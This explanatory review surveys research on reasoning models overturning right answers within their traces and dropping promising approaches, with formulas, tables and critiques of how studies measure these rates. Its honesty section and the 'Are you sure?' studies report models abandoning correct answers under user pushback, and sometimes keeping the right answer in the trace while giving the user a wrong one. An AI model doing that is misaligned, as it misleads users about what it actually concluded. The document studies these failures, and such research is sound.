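# Second-guessing and premature abandonment of correct reasoning in reasoning models

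## What does it mean for a reasoning model to second-guess itself?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace. In it, the model tries approaches, checks steps, backtracks and starts over. This extra writing is a large part of why reasoning models do much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024.

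Writing out their reasoning also gives models new ways to fail. Sometimes a model reaches the right answer in its trace, then keeps writing and replaces it with a wrong one. Sometimes it starts on an approach that would have worked and drops it before it produces a result. "Doubt" and "second-guess" are convenient words for both, but they describe what happens in the text and imply nothing about feelings.

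### Where traces come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The model can't erase what it has written, so it can only take back a bad reasoning step by writing something afterwards. This is why reasoning traces often contain "wait" and "alternatively".

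*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this habit can arise. The researchers started with a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and gave it problems with checkable answers and a template that asked it to reason before answering. The model produced 16 responses, or rollouts, to each problem, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO made the successful ones more likely and the failures less likely. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer (an outcome reward) and for following the format, but not for the quality of its reasoning trace.

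On AIME 2024, a set of American high-school competition problems, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. It began checking its work and trying alternative approaches, though no one had taught it to, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

Smaller models often learn to second-guess themselves by imitating a larger model. DeepSeek also trained existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1, without any reinforcement learning. Such a model presumably writes "wait" because the larger model did, whether or not this helps. Most developers now train models by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning, according to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*.

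### One trace, two failures

Take an easy problem. How many of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? Here is an invented trace, much shorter than a real one:

> The pattern repeats every 15 numbers. From 1 to 15, the numbers that qualify are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, so six per block. But 100 isn't a multiple of 15, so the end will be messy. Alternatively, count the multiples directly. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are in both lists and should be in neither, so 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. Wait. In "or" problems the overlap comes off once, not twice. So 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

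The model then closes the trace and answers 47. The right answer is 41. (47 is what you get if you ignore the words "but not by both".)

This trace has two candidate answers, 41 and 47. A candidate answer is an answer to the whole question that the model states inside the trace, so the "six per block" near the start doesn't count. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to find the candidate answers in real traces. They then sorted each consecutive pair by whether the answer went from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong (with or without a change of answer). Most pairs were confirmations, in which the answer stayed the same. A change from right to wrong, like 41 to 47, is an overturning. A change from wrong to right is a repair, and it can look almost the same in the trace. If the model had written 47 first and then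 "Wait, the question says not both", the same "Wait" would have introduced a correction to 41.

The trace also has two thoughts, meaning stretches that each follow one approach. Here the approaches are counting by blocks of 15 and counting multiples directly. The thought switch comes at "alternatively". The passage after "wait" isn't a switch, because it revises work within the second approach. Real cases are often less clear, so researchers have to decide what counts as a new approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tells human annotators to count a move from prime factoring to the Euclidean algorithm as a change of approach. It tells them not to count a trace that solves x + y = 10, xy = 21 by setting up a quadratic and then factoring it, because both steps belong to one method.

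The model was wrong to drop the blocks. Six full blocks reach 90 and contain 36 qualifying numbers, and the only others up to 100 are 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100, which makes 41. The approach was promising, in the sense that completing it would have given the right answer, and the model abandoned it one short step from the end. Wang, Liu and colleagues named this failure underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025). They distinguished it from a lack of understanding, where a model switches between approaches because none of the ones it finds is useful.

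A single trace can contain both failures, but either can occur without the other. Here the model abandoned the blocks before it had a candidate answer, and it later overturned 41 without changing its approach. The switch didn't cause the error, because the second approach also reached 41.

Overturning and underthinking also need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with an answer key can find an overturning by reading the trace. Underthinking depends on what would have happened had the model kept going, so someone has to finish the abandoned approach to find out. This takes one line for the blocks of 15, but it can take a lot of work and some judgment for a half-page sketch of a geometry proof.

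A more familiar complaint about reasoning models is that they waste tokens. If the model had listed all the numbers after "wait", got 41 again, and answered 41, it would have used extra tokens without changing the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) called this overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. In their best-known example, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model, was asked for the sum of 2 and 3 and produced 13 separate solutions, including conversions to binary and to Roman numerals. The first solution took 39 of the response's 901 tokens, and every solution gave the answer 5.

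The term "overthinking" has since spread to cover several different problems. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) uses it for errors in which a model reaches the correct solution but doesn't commit to it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses "harmful overthinking" for traces that were right at some point but ended wrong. The survey by Hu and colleagues uses "overthinking" for both redundant checking and the dropping of promising paths. A paper that reports reducing overthinking may therefore be about computation, accuracy, or both, and it's worth checking which before comparing numbers.

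### The second look before reasoning models

Models were giving up right answers well before they wrote long reasoning traces. In 2023, people usually got a model to reconsider by prompting it to. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this without giving the model any outside information about whether its answer was right, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. They prompted the model for an initial answer, then told it to review that answer for problems, and finally asked the question again in light of the review.

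After two rounds of self-correction, every model scored lower than before. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, or 13 fewer correct answers in a sample of 200. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%, and GPT-3.5 lost about a point. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer roughly three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse.

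In a separate run, the paper's experimenters used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was correct, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model got no help with the mathematics, since the key was used only to keep correct answers from being reviewed again. So the model could fix a fair number of its mistakes, but without the key it lost those gains by overturning correct answers.

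Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suspected the review prompt of pushing models toward change. There is something to this: when the prompt merely asked Llama-2 to verify its answer and explain, the first round cost it 4 points on GSM8K, against 18.5 with the default wording. (The second round brought it down to 41.5% anyway.)

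The other line of work studied how models respond when a user challenges their answers. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?*. They asked ten models classification questions and then challenged each answer, right or wrong, with a line such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The drop depended on the tone of the challenge. It was about 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and about 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?".

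The models' doubt carried some information, since all ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, but it still lost accuracy because about 88% of its initial answers were right. It lost roughly 9 points by changing right answers and gained at most 3.5 by changing wrong ones. The more accurate a model is to begin with, the more selective it has to be about which answers it changes just to break even. This applies equally to a model that reconsiders in the middle of a trace.

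Newer models are better at keeping correct answers when challenged, but they still sometimes abandon them. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, for eight rounds after each correct answer. All but Claude 4.5 were significantly more consistent than the older GPT-4o. About a quarter of the failures were what the paper labels "Self-Doubt", in which a model abandoned its answer after simple questioning or disagreement that contained no new information.

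### When nobody is asking

When a reasoning model overturns its own answer, the whole revision happens within one response. No user has expressed disapproval, and no second prompt has told the model to look for faults. The two most obvious explanations for the 2023 results, deference to the user and a leading prompt, therefore don't apply. That leaves the effects of training and the text the model has just written as possible explanations.

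A model may be more likely to abandon a correct answer when the argument against it is its own. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after each had answered correctly. Depending on the model, they gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. When the prompt added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, the rate rose for all seven, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, where the model does write every counter-argument itself. The models had their reasoning modes switched off, and a label in a prompt is very different from a real trace.

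Reasoning models have been trained to review their work, if only indirectly, through rewards for ending up right, whereas the models of 2023 mostly had not. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* lists large-scale fine-tuning as one of the conditions under which self-correction works, along with reliable external feedback. One should therefore expect reasoning models to fix more wrong answers and overturn fewer correct ones than GPT-3.5 did. They still overturn some. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a November 2026 study, 100 of 2,936 traces (3.4%) from a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer early on and a wrong one at the end.

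### Why this is a matter of honesty

For the person who asked the question, the failure is invisible. The user of the invented trace gets "47", perhaps with a tidy explanation of how to subtract overlaps, and no hint that the model had 41 a moment earlier and dropped it on a misremembered rule. An ordinary wrong answer reflects something the model failed to work out. This one leaves out something the model did work out, and which the user would very much want to know, if only as a reason to check. Reading the trace would help, but the leading closed models don't show theirs in full. (This is also why most of the research relies on open-weight models, many of them small.)

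In an overturning, the trace ends at the wrong answer and the final response reports that answer accurately, so it would be too strong to call this lying. In other cases the mismatch is starker because the response contradicts the trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found that when users kept pushing back on a correct answer, reasoning models sometimes held to it throughout the trace and then gave the user a wrong one. This accounted for about half of the answers that flipped in thinking mode.

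An overturning is harder to classify, and much depends on whether the model's internal states still represent the discarded answer, 41, as correct in any way by the end. If they don't, the model has made a mistake and faithfully reported the answer it reached. If they do, the model has given the user an answer that it, in some sense, had the information to identify as false.

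## How often does a model overturn a right answer it has already reached?

Small open reasoning models turn an early right answer into a wrong final one in roughly 2 to 4% of traces on mathematics problems. This is the best estimate so far, but it comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the rate for leading closed models could be quite different. Other published figures go as high as 33%. Much of the gap comes from differences in how researchers find the answers inside a trace and what they divide the count by.

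### Finding an answer in the middle of a trace

One way to find the answers a model reaches is to read its trace. Kang and colleagues numbered the lines of each trace and had a second language model, gpt-oss-120b, list every line that states an answer to the question. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem, only to identify lines that give what the question asks for or stop one trivial step short. If the question asks for the last three digits of N, a line that gives N counts. A tentative line such as "So the answer is 5?" also counts.

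Four people checked 426 extracted answers from 100 traces and judged about 94% of the extractions correct. This shows that most of the extracted answers are real, but it doesn't measure how many the extractor missed. Extraction also can't detect an answer that the model could already give but hasn't written down.

The other way is to force an answer. The researcher cuts the trace, adds the marker that closes the reasoning, and writes the opening of a final answer for the model to complete. Repeating this at many points gives a series of answers without changing the original trace. The method detects answers before the model writes them, but it misses any change that is reversed between two cuts. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, cutting every 512 tokens revealed 5 overturnings in 240 traces, and cutting every 256 tokens revealed 7 in the same traces.

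A forced answer may also be one the model hadn't really reached. The same study cut traces at 160 points and closed the reasoning, but did not supply the opening words of the answer. In 69% of cases, the model gave no final answer and tended to resume reasoning. When it did answer, its answer and the forced one were either both right or both wrong 86% of the time.

Forced answers also depend heavily on the text that comes last in the trace. At 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer. An answer forced immediately afterwards was right only 32% of the time. When the model instead kept reasoning after the inserted sentence, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. So a forced answer can change from right to wrong at a point where the model,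 if allowed to continue, would usually still finish with the right answer.

### What the written answers show

Kang and colleagues applied the reading method to eight open-weight models from 2025, ranging from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion (DeepSeek-R1-0528). Each model produced 3,427 rollouts on five sets of math problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American competition), OlympiadBench and MATH-500. More than half of the rollouts are for AIME, because each model attempted each of the 60 AIME problems 32 times.

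Kang and colleagues called the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. In every model, over 90% of reflections were confirmations, and repairs were mostly under 2%. They plotted the share of overturnings but didn't state the number. It must be below 10%, because the remaining reflections also include repairs and changes from one wrong answer to another.

Averaged over the five problem sets, final answers were more accurate than first candidate answers for all eight models, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. So more traces went from a wrong first answer to a right final one than the reverse. This gain took many tokens, with the text after the first candidate answer making up between 17% and 48% of the total.

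However, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones in three of the 40 combinations of eight models and five problem sets. The largest drop was for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on AMC, from 92.8% to 90.7%, a net loss of about 7 right answers in 332 rollouts.

One might worry that the average gain is partly an artefact. If the extractor garbles a right first answer, the trace appears to start wrong and then repair itself. But Kang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on scoring extracted answers. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it wrote a candidate answer, and its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. This is close to the 3.5 points that the model had seemed to gain by continuing. (The detector must sometimes fire too early, so the match shouldn't be taken too literally.)

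### When does reconsidering pay?

Suppose a model's first candidate answer is right in a share p of traces. Of those right answers, it ends up overturning a share q. Of the wrong ones, it ends up repairing a share r. Then

final accuracy = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that get fixed. Subtracting p leaves the change in accuracy, (1 − p)r − pq. Reconsidering therefore lowers accuracy when pq is larger than (1 − p)r, or equivalently when

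q/r > (1 − p)/p

A model that gets 900 of 1,000 problems right at first (p = 0.9) gains 20 right answers if it repairs 20% of its 100 wrong ones. Overturning just 2.2% of its 900 right answers cancels that gain, so the threshold ratio of overturn rate to repair rate is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A model that starts with 300 right (p = 0.3) gains 140 by repairing 20% of its 700 wrong answers, and it would have to overturn 47% of its right answers to cancel that gain. Its threshold is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

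This is why GPT-4 lost accuracy in the FlipFlop experiment even though its doubts were well aimed. Its high starting accuracy puts the threshold near 0.14, and its q/r was at least 0.34. (At least, because some of the changed wrong answers may have stayed wrong.)

The condition is pure arithmetic and doesn't depend on why answers change. In practice, the three quantities are correlated. Harder problems lower p, which makes the condition easier to meet, but they probably also make right answers less stable and wrong ones harder to fix.

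A net gain in accuracy doesn't show how often a model overturns right answers. In Kang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%. The model could have achieved this by correcting 19% of its wrong first answers and overturning none of the right ones, or by correcting 27% and overturning 2%.

### What to divide by

Qwen3-8B repaired at least 19% of its wrong first answers even though repairs were mostly under 2% of reflections, because the two percentages have different denominators. The model stated between 3.7 and 6.9 candidate answers per trace, depending on the problem set, so a single trace contributes several reflections. Most of these are confirmations, and many come from traces whose first answer was right, which left nothing to repair.

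The number of reflections also varies a lot between models. On MATH-500, Magistral-Small produced 9.3 candidate answers per trace and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only 2.5. If 1% of reflections overturned a right answer in both models, this would happen about eight times per hundred traces in Magistral and once or twice in the DeepSeek model. A model's rate per reflection can also fall just because it restates its answer more often, even if it overturns as many right answers as before.

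In *Conserved Verdicts*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one in 100 of 2,936 traces (3.4%) on the harder MATH-500 problems. Another 1,989 traces were right both early and at the end, so the model overturned its answer in 4.8% of the traces that were right early. In total, 698 traces ended wrong, and 14.3% of those had been right early.

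These rates answer different questions, so none of them is the "real" rate. The 4.8% is closest to q in the formula above. A developer can use the 14.3% to see what share of errors would disappear if the model never overturned anything, but that share can rise when the model gets better. If training removed half of the other errors and left these 100 alone, overturning would account for 25% of the errors that remained.

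*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* uses a share of this last kind. A judge model, GPT-5, sorts each wrong response into one of four categories. It must choose "overthinking" whenever the right answer appears anywhere in the trace, even if an ordinary arithmetic slip followed. This rule makes the category about as large as it can be.

### Answers that flicker

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with short numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing a tool from a list.

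The forced answers often changed only briefly. Datta and colleagues counted a short-lived flip whenever the answer changed and came back within three sentences. They found between 1.0 and 2.3 of these flips per trace on the multiple-choice questions and between 3.4 and 5.8 on the numeric ones, depending on the model. They then smoothed the series by ignoring any new answer until it had held for several sentences. This cut the average number of changes per trace from between 7 and 14 to between 1 and 3 on the numeric problems, and from 14.3 to 2.1 on the newer AIME 2026 problems.

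In many traces the answer never changed at all, and what the model would have said before reasoning was what it said at the end. The share depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Traces in which the forced answer never changed (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% |
| Numeric mathematics | 8–31% |

The paper's best-known figure, that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, is an average over all four tasks. It includes 1,000 tool-choice queries, where answers almost never changed, and only 500 numeric ones, where the model changed its answer in 81% of traces. The 32% also seems to come from the smoothed series; the unsmoothed figures give about 37%. "Decide early" is therefore a poor description of a model doing mathematics, though it is a fair one of a model picking a tool.

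Datta and colleagues didn't record whether each change was for better or worse, so their data don't include how often models overturned right answers. In many of the changes, the model presumably replaced a blind guess with an answer it had worked out. The data do show that a single right answer partway through a trace is weak evidence that the model had settled on it.

*Thinking Past the Answer* reports the highest published rates. The study forced the model to answer before any reasoning and again at every line break. If any of these answers was right but the final one was wrong, the trace counted as overturning a right answer. By this definition, Qwen3 overturned a right answer on 22.1% of questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 33.3% in AIME 2025. But GPQA is multiple-choice and its traces averaged about 125 lines, so a model wavering between options has a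 good chance of landing on the right one at least once.

The paper argues that if lucky guesses explained the counts, the rate should be higher for multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Across several models that reason about images, the rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out flicker, since Datta and colleagues found more short-lived flips on numeric problems than on multiple-choice ones. The free-form questions may also have been harder.

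*Conserved Verdicts* found that a forced answer went from right to wrong at some point in 10.9% of traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 9.9% from the 7-billion one. Most of those traces recovered by the end, so the rate depends heavily on whether they count as overturned answers.

### Continuing from a right answer

The cleanest test is to let a model continue several times from a point where it has the right answer and count how often it ends up wrong. *Conserved Verdicts* did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The researchers found 379 traces with a right forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens, went back to the first cut where that answer appeared, and had the model write four new continuations from there. They chose these points without looking at how the traces ended, since choosing only the failures would guarantee a high rate.

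Of these continuations, 3.6% ended wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2%). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, only 48% of new continuations kept it, compared with 98% at the other points.

The larger set of 2,936 traces, eight for each of 367 problems, has the same pattern. Ten problems account for 40% of the overturnings, and on five problems the model overturned a right answer in at least five of its eight attempts. Overturning looks more like a weakness that a given model has on particular problems than a random lapse, since one would expect no problems like those five if it were equally likely on every problem. The average of 3 or 4% combines many problems where the risk is close to zero with a few where it is around a half.

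The researchers also counted how often other models overturned a right answer, using one trace per problem. The table below shows these counts alongside those from the looser definitions.

| What counts as an overturning | Model and problems | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right within 2,048 tokens, wrong at the end (*Conserved Verdicts*) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 3.4% |
| Same | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 3.0% |
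| Same | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 2.2% |
| Same | Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 2.2% |
| Same | Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | 1.9% |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 3.8% |
| Any change from right to wrong, even if later undone (*Conserved Verdicts*) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 10.9% |
| Right at any line, wrong at the end (*Thinking Past the Answer*) | Qwen3, GPQA | 22.1% |
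| Same | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 33.3% |

Qwen3.5-2B, the only model here from 2026, has the lowest rate, at 1.9% (7 of 367 traces, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.9%). Seven traces are too few to conclude that newer models overturn right answers less often.

The study also has little data on very hard problems. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never overturned a right answer in 120 traces, but it had reached one early in only 12 of them. Zero out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of 25% among such traces.

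### Do long traces do more harm than good?

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) argue that models repair more answers than they overturn overall, but still do damage late in a long trace. They ran DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500, and appended "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they report that overturnings outnumber repairs beyond about 7,000 tokens, and that accuracy peaks at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and falls to 54.9% with 16,000.

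The numbers behind this claim are inconsistent. According to its caption, the main table counts all changes from each budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the count should never rise as the starting budget increases, because fewer steps remain. But the number of overturned right answers rises from 31 when counting from 1,000 tokens to 83 when counting from 16,000, where it should be zero. The rows can't be counts for single 500-token steps either, because sixty problems can't produce 83 changes in one step, or the 142 repairs in the first row.

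The table also conflicts with the reported accuracies. From 2,000 tokens onwards, it lists 118 repairs and 38 overturned right answers, a net gain of 80 on a 60-question test. Accuracy over the same range rose from 37.8% to 54.9%, a gain of about 10 questions.

The accuracies are also inconsistent with how the models were tested. Each model answered each problem once per budget, with no randomness in sampling, so every accuracy should correspond to a whole number of problems out of 60. Thirty-three right answers would be 55.0% and 34 would be 56.7%, so 55.8% isn't possible. The decline from 55.8% to 54.9% is about half a problem. The p-value for the crucial ratio at 7,000 tokens is 0.038 in the text but 0.014 in the table.

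Zhou and colleagues anticipated the objection that appending "Wait" could itself cause the overturning. To answer it, they let DeepSeek-R1-32B finish naturally on 560 problems, the 60 from AIME and the 500 from MATH-500. Their breakdown by length implies that it got about 55% of them right. Even if it failed every AIME problem, it could have scored at most 62% on MATH-500, well below the 90.8% that the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored in Kang and colleagues' tests.

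There may be an explanation for all this, such as mislabelled tables or repeated sampling that the paper doesn't describe. As published, though, the study can't support a conclusion about when overturning starts to dominate. This matters because later papers cite the study, as *Conserved Verdicts* does for the observation that accuracy falls at long budgets.

Even a sound measurement of falling accuracy wouldn't show that answers were getting worse. If three of four traces hold a right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50% without any answer changing. This happens often, since models tend to finish easy problems first. In *Conserved Verdicts*, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. When the same traces were followed over time, their accuracy rose by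 8.5 points, but the loss of finished traces, most of them right, lowered the overall figure by 16.8 points.

Other evidence suggests that stopping a model early is risky. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as it was confident in an intermediate answer. It got 44% of hard mathematics problems right, compared with 55% when it finished its reasoning.

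The most extensive measurements are in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026). Guan, Li and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, sampling 16 traces for each question. They cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens and forced 16 answers at every cut to estimate how likely the model was to be right at that point. They then compared the best cut in each trace with the end.

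Accuracy at the end was lower by 1.8 points on MATH-500, 4.9 on AIME (2024 to 2026), 12.4 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, and 17.0 on GPQA. The method overstates these losses. Suppose a model has a steady 50% chance of being right throughout a trace. With 16 answers at each of 20 or 30 cuts, it will get 11 or 12 right at some cut by luck alone, and the end of the trace will look much worse by comparison. This effect should be largest where models are unsure of their answers, which may partly explain the large loss on GPQA. On MATH-500, where luck matters less, the loss is close to what *Conserved Verdicts* found: stopping every trace at its best point would have gained 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the 7-billion one.

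Guan and colleagues also compared each cut with the one before. Early in a trace, gains in accuracy were more common than losses. Later, most steps changed nothing, and losses outnumbered gains in some intervals. This is a much weaker version of the claim that Zhou and colleagues made, but it rests on far better data. Only long traces reach the later cuts, however, so the balance there may reflect the hard problems that produce long traces.

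*Conserved Verdicts* includes one test at this length that avoids the problem by following the same traces throughout. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model ran to 16,384 tokens, 3.3% of traces lost an early right answer, compared with 2.5% when the same traces were cut off at 4,096. Traces still running after 4,096 tokens improved by a net 7.9 points by 16,384, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 21.8.

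## How often does a model drop a promising line before finishing it?

No one has a reliable figure yet. The main published estimate comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that could have led to the right answer. But they used two language models to classify thoughts as promising or not, and at the measured error rate, this method could have produced a figure that high even if none of the responses contained a promising thought.

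### Splitting traces and judging the pieces

Wang and colleagues mainly tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions chosen from GPQA for their quality. They also tested an early preview of R1, but not on GPQA, because its web interface allowed only 50 messages a day. They published the work at NeurIPS later in 2025, with the same main claims.

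To split the traces into thoughts, they first read some of QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and collected phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional language model, then searched every response for these phrases and classified each one as a real change or a habit of style. This filters out false alarms but misses switches that don't use one of the phrases. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which the model gets stuck on the angles and arcs of a polygon and moves to a new method with "Let me think about the coordinates". A splitter that searches for "alternatively" would probably treat the two methods as one thought.

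On average, wrong responses used 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones and switched thoughts about 5.2 times as often, which implies that their thoughts were typically shorter, by roughly a third. Two conventional models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote responses of about the same length whether the answer was right or wrong.

The difference in length also appears in newer models and outside mathematics. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that reasoning models of all sizes and from different developers typically wrote more tokens on questions they got wrong. Part of such a gap can come from the token limit, because a response that reaches the limit before answering counts as wrong and is also as long as a response can be. MiroThinker 1.5 30B, one of the two models with an unusually large share of very long wrong responses, hit the limit 13% of the time.

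Wang and colleagues used two judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to tell underthinking from a lack of useful ideas. They gave each judge the problem, a thought and the correct answer, and asked it to check the thought, carry it through to the answer if that seemed possible, and rate out of 2 how confident it was of solving the problem from there. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2.

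By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, and in more than half of them, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. The first few thoughts passed more often than later ones.

The paper's main example is a response by QwQ-32B-Preview with 25 thoughts. In the first, the model recognised that two equations in the problem describe ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). It dropped this idea after 411 tokens, wrote another 7,270, and finished with a guess that nothing in the trace supported.

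Recognising the ellipses is a good start, but most of the solution remains, so whether the thought is promising depends on which model has to finish it. One of the judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scores 61.4% on AIME 2024 unaided, compared with 38.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview, and it also had the answer when judging. Some thoughts that passed may therefore have been promising for the judge but not for the model that wrote them.

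### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues also defined a score that measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought. For N wrong responses,

underthinking score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and T̂ᵢ is the number from its beginning to the end of its first correct thought. If no thought is correct, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response adds 0, because the model is taken not to have understood the problem. The ellipse response gets 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946.

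The score depends heavily on how much the model writes after dropping the thought. If QwQ-32B-Preview had dropped the same thought and made the same wrong guess after 1,000 tokens, the response would have scored 0.589. The score is therefore closer to a measure of wasted tokens than of missed opportunities, and a developer could lower it just by making the model guess sooner.

These are the published scores, as percentages. The numbers of wrong responses follow from the accuracies and the sizes of the test sets.

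| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Wrong responses | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 21 | 58.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 83.6% | 22 | 61.5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 10 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 80 | 48.3 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 53 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 16 | 65.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 46.7% | 16 | 75.7 |
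| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 8 | 37.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on all three test sets but has a worse underthinking score on two of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may reason at greater length and less effectively when it is unsure. The pattern could also arise without any change in how a model reasons, because the score is calculated only from wrong answers.

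Suppose model A fails 20 problems. On ten of them it never produces a useful idea, which gives an underthinking score of 0, and on the other ten it drops a good idea early, which gives a score of 0.9. Its average is 0.45. Model B behaves identically, except that it solves five of the problems on which A produced no useful idea. B therefore fails only 15 problems, and its average underthinking score rises to 0.60, even though it did better than A on five problems and worse on none. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models fail.

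Some of the scores also rest on very few responses. DeepSeek-R1's 37.0 on AIME 2024 comes from eight responses, so a single one could move it by up to 12 points. The paper also includes a larger sample, with 32 responses to each problem, that can serve as a check. It uses a variant of the score that counts right responses as 0. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.6 on this variant, with 26.2% of its responses wrong. Dividing 14.6 by 26.2% gives an average of about 56 per wrong response, well above 37. The same calculation for QwQ-32B-Preview gives 66, close to the 65.0 in the table. DeepSeek-R1's apparent lead of 28 points on AIME therefore shrinks to about 10 with more data.

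### How much of the 70% could be judging error?

To test the judges, Wang and colleagues took the last thought from QwQ-32B-Preview's response to each of 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Thirty-five of these thoughts ended in the right answer and 55 in a wrong one. The researchers shortened the right thoughts so that both groups averaged about 278 tokens. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the right thoughts and 81.8% of the wrong ones, which means they labeled 10 of the 55 wrong thoughts correct.

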